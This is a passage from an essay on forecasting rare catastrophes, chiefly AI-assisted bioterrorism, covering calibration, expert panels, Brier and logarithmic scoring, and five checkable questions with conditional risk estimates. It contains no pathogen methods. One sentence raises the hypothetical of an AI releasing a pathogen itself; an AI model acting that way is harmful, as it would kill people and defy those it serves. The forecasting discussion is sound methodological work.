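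Nobody knew the death toll in advance, and the war's supporters expected other benefits. Stern and Wiener cite an estimate that deposing Hussein would save 10,000 to 20,000 Iraqi lives a year, though it assumed that he would keep killing at his past rate if left in power and that no chaos would follow his removal. They doubt that the government weighed these things carefully, and think it might well have decided differently if it had. The war also created a danger of the kind it was supposed to prevent. Bergen points out that it brought some of Hussein's former officials together with al-Qaeda in Iraq, the group that later built the chlorine bombs.

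Officials have little reason to fear this kind of mistake. The journalist James Fallows, whom Mueller and Stewart quote, observes that a politician who supports more security can never be proved wrong. If no attack comes, the politician can say the measures worked, and if one does, that the country needed more of them. A politician who wants to spend less will get the blame for any later attack.

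Before 11 September, though, the government had made the opposite mistake. According to Stern and Wiener, it had not made aviation security a priority because nobody had hijacked an American airliner since 1986. But fifteen years without a hijacking are statistically compatible with a risk as high as 18 percent a year. The attacks killed nearly 3,000 people and, by Mueller and Stewart's estimate, cost about 200 billion dollars. If the chance of such an attack had been only 1 percent a year, halving it would have been worth a billion dollars a year. Some of the best protection cost much less than that. Passengers and crew became more alert after the attacks, and as a result they have stopped two men who tried to blow up airliners, one with a bomb in his shoe and the other with one in his underwear.

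## How to make forecasts of such attacks that can be checked

In the cost-benefit example above, restrictions on AI were worth their cost only if the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic was above 0.4 percent, so forecasts of 0.3 percent and 1 percent would lead to opposite decisions. Nobody can find out which forecast is right by waiting for epidemics.

Years without an epidemic barely help to distinguish the two figures, as with the forecasts of 0.3 and 1.5 percent discussed earlier. It would take about 425 such years in a row to favour 0.3 percent over 1 percent by 20 to 1. Even if the lower figure were right, there would be a 72 percent chance of at least one epidemic in that time, and each one would shift the odds back towards the higher figure by a factor of 3.3. Allowing for such epidemics, evidence that strong would take nearly 900 years on average to accumulate, and the risk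 would hardly stay the same for that long.

We can measure calibration much faster on more ordinary events. If a forecaster gives a 20 percent chance to events that happen 10 percent of the time, we would need, on average, about 80 unrelated questions to detect her error with the same confidence. One of the forecasters interviewed in RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices* prefers midrange forecasts of quantities to yes-or-no questions about rare events. For epidemics, this means asking many questions about events that would make an epidemic more or less likely, worded so that everyone can agree on what happened.

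### Writing the question

A checkable question specifies an event, a threshold, a place, a deadline and who will decide the answer. Lugar's "major biological terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities" could become the question "Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2036, will a non-state actor anywhere in the world deliberately release a germ or toxin that kills at least 100 people, according to the World Health Organization or the government of the country concerned?"

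Some outcomes will still be ambiguous, because investigators can't always establish where a disease came from. The organisers of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament addressed this problem for laboratory leaks, as Bridget Williams describes in a post on the tournament's biological questions. If an outbreak kills at least 1,000 people, a panel estimates the chance that the germ escaped from a laboratory, and a 30 percent chance counts as 0.3 of a leak. A panel could similarly estimate the chance that an attacker would have failed without AI.

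Forecasters should also say what they assume governments will do. The tournament asked for a single estimate that took everything into account, so participants had to guess which policies governments would adopt. Williams suggests asking for forecasts conditional on policies instead. Forecasters should give one estimate with new precautions and one without. The biosecurity experts did this in 2025, but Allison did not in 2004.

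Probabilities are much clearer as numbers than as words. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, cite a survey in which readers took "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20 to 80 percent. The AI executives used that phrase in their June 2026 letter. The paper also describes how the US Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion a 30 percent chance of success but told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean good odds.

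Precise numbers help most when the probability is very small, as the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman explains on the website of the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which is interested in forecasting mass atrocities. If a survey's lowest answer is "under 10 percent," an expert who believes the probability is 0.3 percent and one who believes it is 1 percent will tick the same box. Booker and colleagues suggest a logarithmic scale for experts who think in powers of ten.

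### Choosing and questioning the panel

Booker and colleagues want the panel to represent the whole field, and would invite most of its members if the field is small. This is hard in biosecurity because nobody has a list of them. The organisers of the 2022 tournament recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk. They found 14 experts on biological risk, of whom only seven completed the final survey, and Williams warns that the group was not representative. Future organisers would do better to pick names at random from the attendance list of a general conference on health security and to publish how many people refused. People who are worried about attacks might still be more likely to accept, but readers could see how serious that problem might be.

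Booker and colleagues would ask experts only about their own fields. They would start with a broad question, follow it with detailed ones about its parts, and then let the experts revise their first answer. This can expose contradictions in the experts' answers. In the tournament, experts generally rated engineered pathogens as more dangerous than superforecasters did, but the two groups gave fairly similar forecasts for laboratory leaks and for the use of biological weapons. Some people's overall estimates may not have matched their estimates of the parts. Williams also suggests that the experts may have been thinking of a danger that no question covered, such as an AI releasing a pathogen itself.

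For each quantity, experts should give a best estimate first, then a low and a high one, and explain their reasoning. The explanations show whether the experts disagree about the facts or only about what to count. In the tournament, most forecasters started from a base rate of zero for terrorist attacks with biological weapons that kill at least 1,000 people, because there had been none, but others wanted to count attempts too.

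But explaining how an epidemic might start could help someone start one, so the organisers asked for numbers without explanations on the most catastrophic pathogens. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the numbers and the general reasons, and let a few vetted reviewers read the details.

Lugar could have published every answer under a letter, as Booker and colleagues suggest, and still kept his promise not to attribute answers to individuals. Readers could then have seen whether expert A was pessimistic about everything, and scored her forecasts later. Booker and colleagues also advise keeping a full record of the work. GovAI has published two versions of Luca Righetti's main result. In its full report, AI could raise the annual risk of an epidemic from 0.15 to 1.0 percent, but its summary page gives 0.1 to 0.6 percent. The difference may have an innocent explanation, such as a revision,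 but anyone scoring the forecast has to know which version counts.

I would teach experts what a probability is rather than follow Booker and colleagues' advice to avoid the term with those who aren't used to it. They list "propensity" and "likelihood" among the alternatives, but nobody can score a propensity.

Even a careful survey may produce numbers that are too high. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (2022) reports that people tend to overestimate the chance of rare events. The Forecasting Research Institute says in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that people usually ignore very unlikely events but give them too much weight when asked about them, so merely asking about an epidemic could inflate the answers. Researchers could also ask about a few rare events whose frequency is known, such as earthquakes that kill 100,000 people,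 to see how far the same experts overestimate those.

### Scoring the answers

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) points out that someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they actually believe. The table shows this for someone who believes an event has a 20 percent chance of happening.

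| Reported chance | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.200 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.0025 | 0.183 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.160 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.250 |

If her belief is *q* and her report is *r*, her expected score is

*q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*r* − *q*)².

She can't change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only if she reports her true belief. The differences have to be squared because otherwise she could expect a better score by lying. With plain differences, her expected score would be 0.32 if she honestly said 20 percent and 0.20 if she said zero.

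For rare events, though, the Brier score hardly rewards accuracy. Someone who believes the probability is 1 percent but reports 0.3 percent worsens her expected score by only 0.007², or 0.00005. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) gives the logarithmic score as another strictly proper rule. In its simplest form, the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. If an epidemic occurs, the penalty is 4.6 for a forecast of 1 percent, 5.8 for 0.3 percent, and infinite for zero. This discourages false certainty, but there are still few epidemics to score forecasts against. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that evaluating forecasts of rare events can require large samples even with suitable scores.

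Proper rules also assume that forecasters care only about their average score. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) gives the example of an analyst who believes a project has a 75 percent chance of success. If he says so, he may be paid as little as 43.75. That figure fits a rule that pays 100 minus 100 times the Brier score. Under that rule, an honest answer would pay him 81.25 on average, but he might prefer to say 50 percent, which guarantees him 75. Experts who fear embarrassment more than they value being right might drift towards 50 percent for the same reason.

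### Two tests of forecasts about AI and biology

Forecasters have already faced two direct tests on AI and biology, and they erred in opposite directions.

Before the results of the 2025 laboratory trial were known, Parry and colleagues asked 77 people what share of novices would complete the three core tasks.

| Median forecast | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
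| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The median forecast for the AI group was about five times too high. Chance can't explain an error that large, because the result would be unlikely if the true success rate were above about 13 percent. Even the superforecasters' forecast of 16 percent was too high.

The superforecasters came closest and the virologists did worst, but the differences between the groups weren't statistically significant. The virologists also did better in one respect. Their medians imply that AI would make success only 1.33 times as likely, while the superforecasters' imply that AI would double it. The trial's own statistical model later put the figure at 1.32. The virologists seem to have greatly overestimated what novices can do in a laboratory, but not how much AI would help them. (A ratio of medians is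 only a rough guide to what individuals believed.)

The median outbreak forecast fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent three months later, when 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the result. Twenty-six people lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The forecasters had also seen one another's forecasts, which may explain some of the changes. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, the median fell from 0.18 to 0.10 percent.

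The other test was a forecast in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study. Most participants expected AI to match a top team of virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so about two months after the survey ended. AI had probably also met another of the study's conditions, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

AI passed the virology test earlier than forecasters expected. They also expected it to help novices a great deal in the laboratory, but it gave them little or no help. Lowering every forecast about AI would have improved the predictions of the laboratory trial but worsened the error about the virology test.

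The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants in the 2022 tournament similarly underestimated AI's scores on several tests but overestimated progress in green technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. People may underestimate progress in software and overestimate progress in whatever someone has to build or do by hand, though this is based on a small number of cases.

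### Should we trust the superforecasters' lower numbers?

In a 2024 study, Williams and colleagues asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median expert said 5 percent and the median superforecaster 1 percent. A sample of the American public said 10 percent. The question covered any use of nuclear weapons, and participants were mainly thinking about wars between states, so their answers are weak evidence about terrorism.

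If no such catastrophe happens by 2045, that will only slightly favour the superforecasters, who gave that outcome a probability of 0.99, over the experts, who gave it 0.95. But the researchers also asked about events that could happen much sooner. The median expert put the chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030 at 25 percent, and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of catastrophe, from 5 to 10 percent. To be consistent, the expert should lower the estimate to about 3.3 percent if there is no invasion, since 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 3.3 = 5. In 2030 we can check whether China invaded and whether the experts revised their estimates consistently.

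The best argument for trusting superforecasters is that they have a record of accurate forecasts and weren't drawn to their field by fear. But Williams says it is an open question whether skill shown mostly on short-term questions carries over to longer-term ones.

Low forecasts of rare events also tend to look good whether or not they are right. Suppose 100 unrelated disasters each have a 1 percent chance of happening. There is a 37 percent chance that none happens, in which case a forecaster who said zero every time gets a perfect Brier score and beats one who correctly said 1 percent. In the tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat the simple rule of predicting no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen.

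On the 38 tournament questions that have been settled, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, but the superforecasters did worse than the experts on AI. AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. Across four AI tests, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts gave them 24.6 percent. The institute found no correlation between accuracy on the settled questions and beliefs about long-term risks.

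*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) discusses how slowly feedback on such questions comes. One substitute for slow feedback is reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what another group of skilled forecasters will say. This method produces scores at once and gives forecasters a reason to think carefully, but if both groups share a mistake, it rewards them for repeating it.

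I would give the superforecasters somewhat more weight on how many people will attempt an attack, because specialists in a threat are more likely to be worried about it. I would give the superforecasters less weight on what AI models will be able to do. A mixed panel's median is probably better than either group's for most questions, since the tournament's median forecasts were considerably more accurate than a typical participant's.

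### Five questions in place of one

The claim "AI will let terrorists cause a pandemic" can't be checked because it has no date, probability or definitions. We can first replace it with an estimate of the annual chance that a non-state actor deliberately causes an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people. A reasonable starting estimate is 0.2 percent, roughly what Righetti's model gives if AI helps novices as much as the laboratory trial suggested.

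The following questions could all be settled by 31 December 2029:

1. In a new randomised trial with at least 75 novices in each group, do at least 25 percent of those with AI complete the 2025 trial's three core tasks, while no more than 10 percent of those with only the internet do?
2. Does a controlled trial find that AI at least doubles the share of trained biologists who can complete a difficult but harmless laboratory project?
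3. Do prosecutors in any country charge someone with trying to obtain or make a contagious pathogen in order to kill at least 100 people, on behalf of no government?
4. Does an American law in force require everyone who sells synthetic DNA to American customers to screen both orders and customers?
5. Does a model that anyone can download score at least 61 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, the best score the Hindustan Times reported for recent models?

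The chances of a "yes" in the table are my guesses. The average of the two new estimates, weighted by how likely each answer is, must equal the current 0.2 percent. Otherwise, the forecaster already expects to raise or lower her estimate on average, and should do so now.

| Question | Chance of "yes" | Annual risk if "yes" | Annual risk if "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Novices | 10% | 0.47% | 0.17% |
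| 2. Trained biologists | 20% | 0.27% | 0.18% |
| 3. Attempts | 26% | 0.33% | 0.15% |
| 4. DNA screening | 40% | 0.17% | 0.22% |
| 5. Downloadable model | 85% | 0.21% | 0.16% |

For the first question, the increase comes from Parry and colleagues, whose forecasters raised their estimate from 0.3 to 0.7 percent on the assumption that 25 percent of novices would succeed with AI and 5 percent without it. The forecasters expected only 11 percent to succeed with AI in a 2030 trial, so 25 percent by 2029 would be a large surprise. If nobody runs the trial, the question is void and the estimate does not change. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* says the main barrier to more trials is a lack of talented people, especially to run operations, rather than cost.

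For trained biologists, I assume that a "yes" makes the risk 1.5 times what it would be after a "no". With Righetti's inputs, doubling the number of biologists with doctorates who could make a dangerous virus would raise the total number of people both able and willing by about half.

The third question tests whether forecasters are again expecting too many attackers. Charges would be imperfect evidence, because a government might keep a serious plot secret or prosecute a fantasist. National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) explains that Bayesian reasoning can allow for both missed warnings and false alarms. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that serious attackers are fairly common and the risk is 0.5 percent a year, and a 75 percent chance that they are rare and the risk is 0.1 percent. Suppose also that the chance of public charges within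 three years is 60 percent if attackers are common and 15 percent if they are rare. If there are charges, the probability that attackers are common rises to

0.25 × 0.6 / (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.15) = 0.57,

and the estimated risk rises to 0.33 percent. Without charges, the probability falls to 14 percent and the estimate to 0.15 percent.

I assume that an American law on DNA screening would reduce the risk by 20 percent. Experts expected a much larger reduction from screening in all major economies combined with safeguards on AI models.

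A "yes" to the last question would probably produce the most alarming headlines, but it should barely change the estimate, because a forecaster who is 85 percent sure that downloadable models will reach that score has already included most of the danger. A "no", which the same forecaster gives only a 15 percent chance, should change the estimate much more.

If we treat the five answers as independent, the most likely combination is "no" to the first four questions and "yes" to the last, which would lower the estimate from 0.2 percent to about 0.13 percent. The worst combination would raise it to about 1.2 percent, and the best would lower it to 0.08 percent. The 1.2 percent figure is probably too high, because better models could lead to a "yes" on both of the first two questions, and multiplying the two increases would then count some of the same danger twice. By comparison, three years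 without an epidemic would lower the estimate only to 0.199 percent.

People who disagree with my numbers can publish their own. Suppose a worried biologist gives the novice trial a 40 percent chance of a "yes" and a sceptic gives it 5 percent. If the answer is "yes", the biologist gets a Brier score of 0.36 and the sceptic 0.90, where lower is better. If it is "no", the biologist gets 0.16 and the sceptic 0.0025. A better score on one question could be luck, but after several dozen such questions we would have a good idea of whose forecasts to trust on the steps towards an attack.
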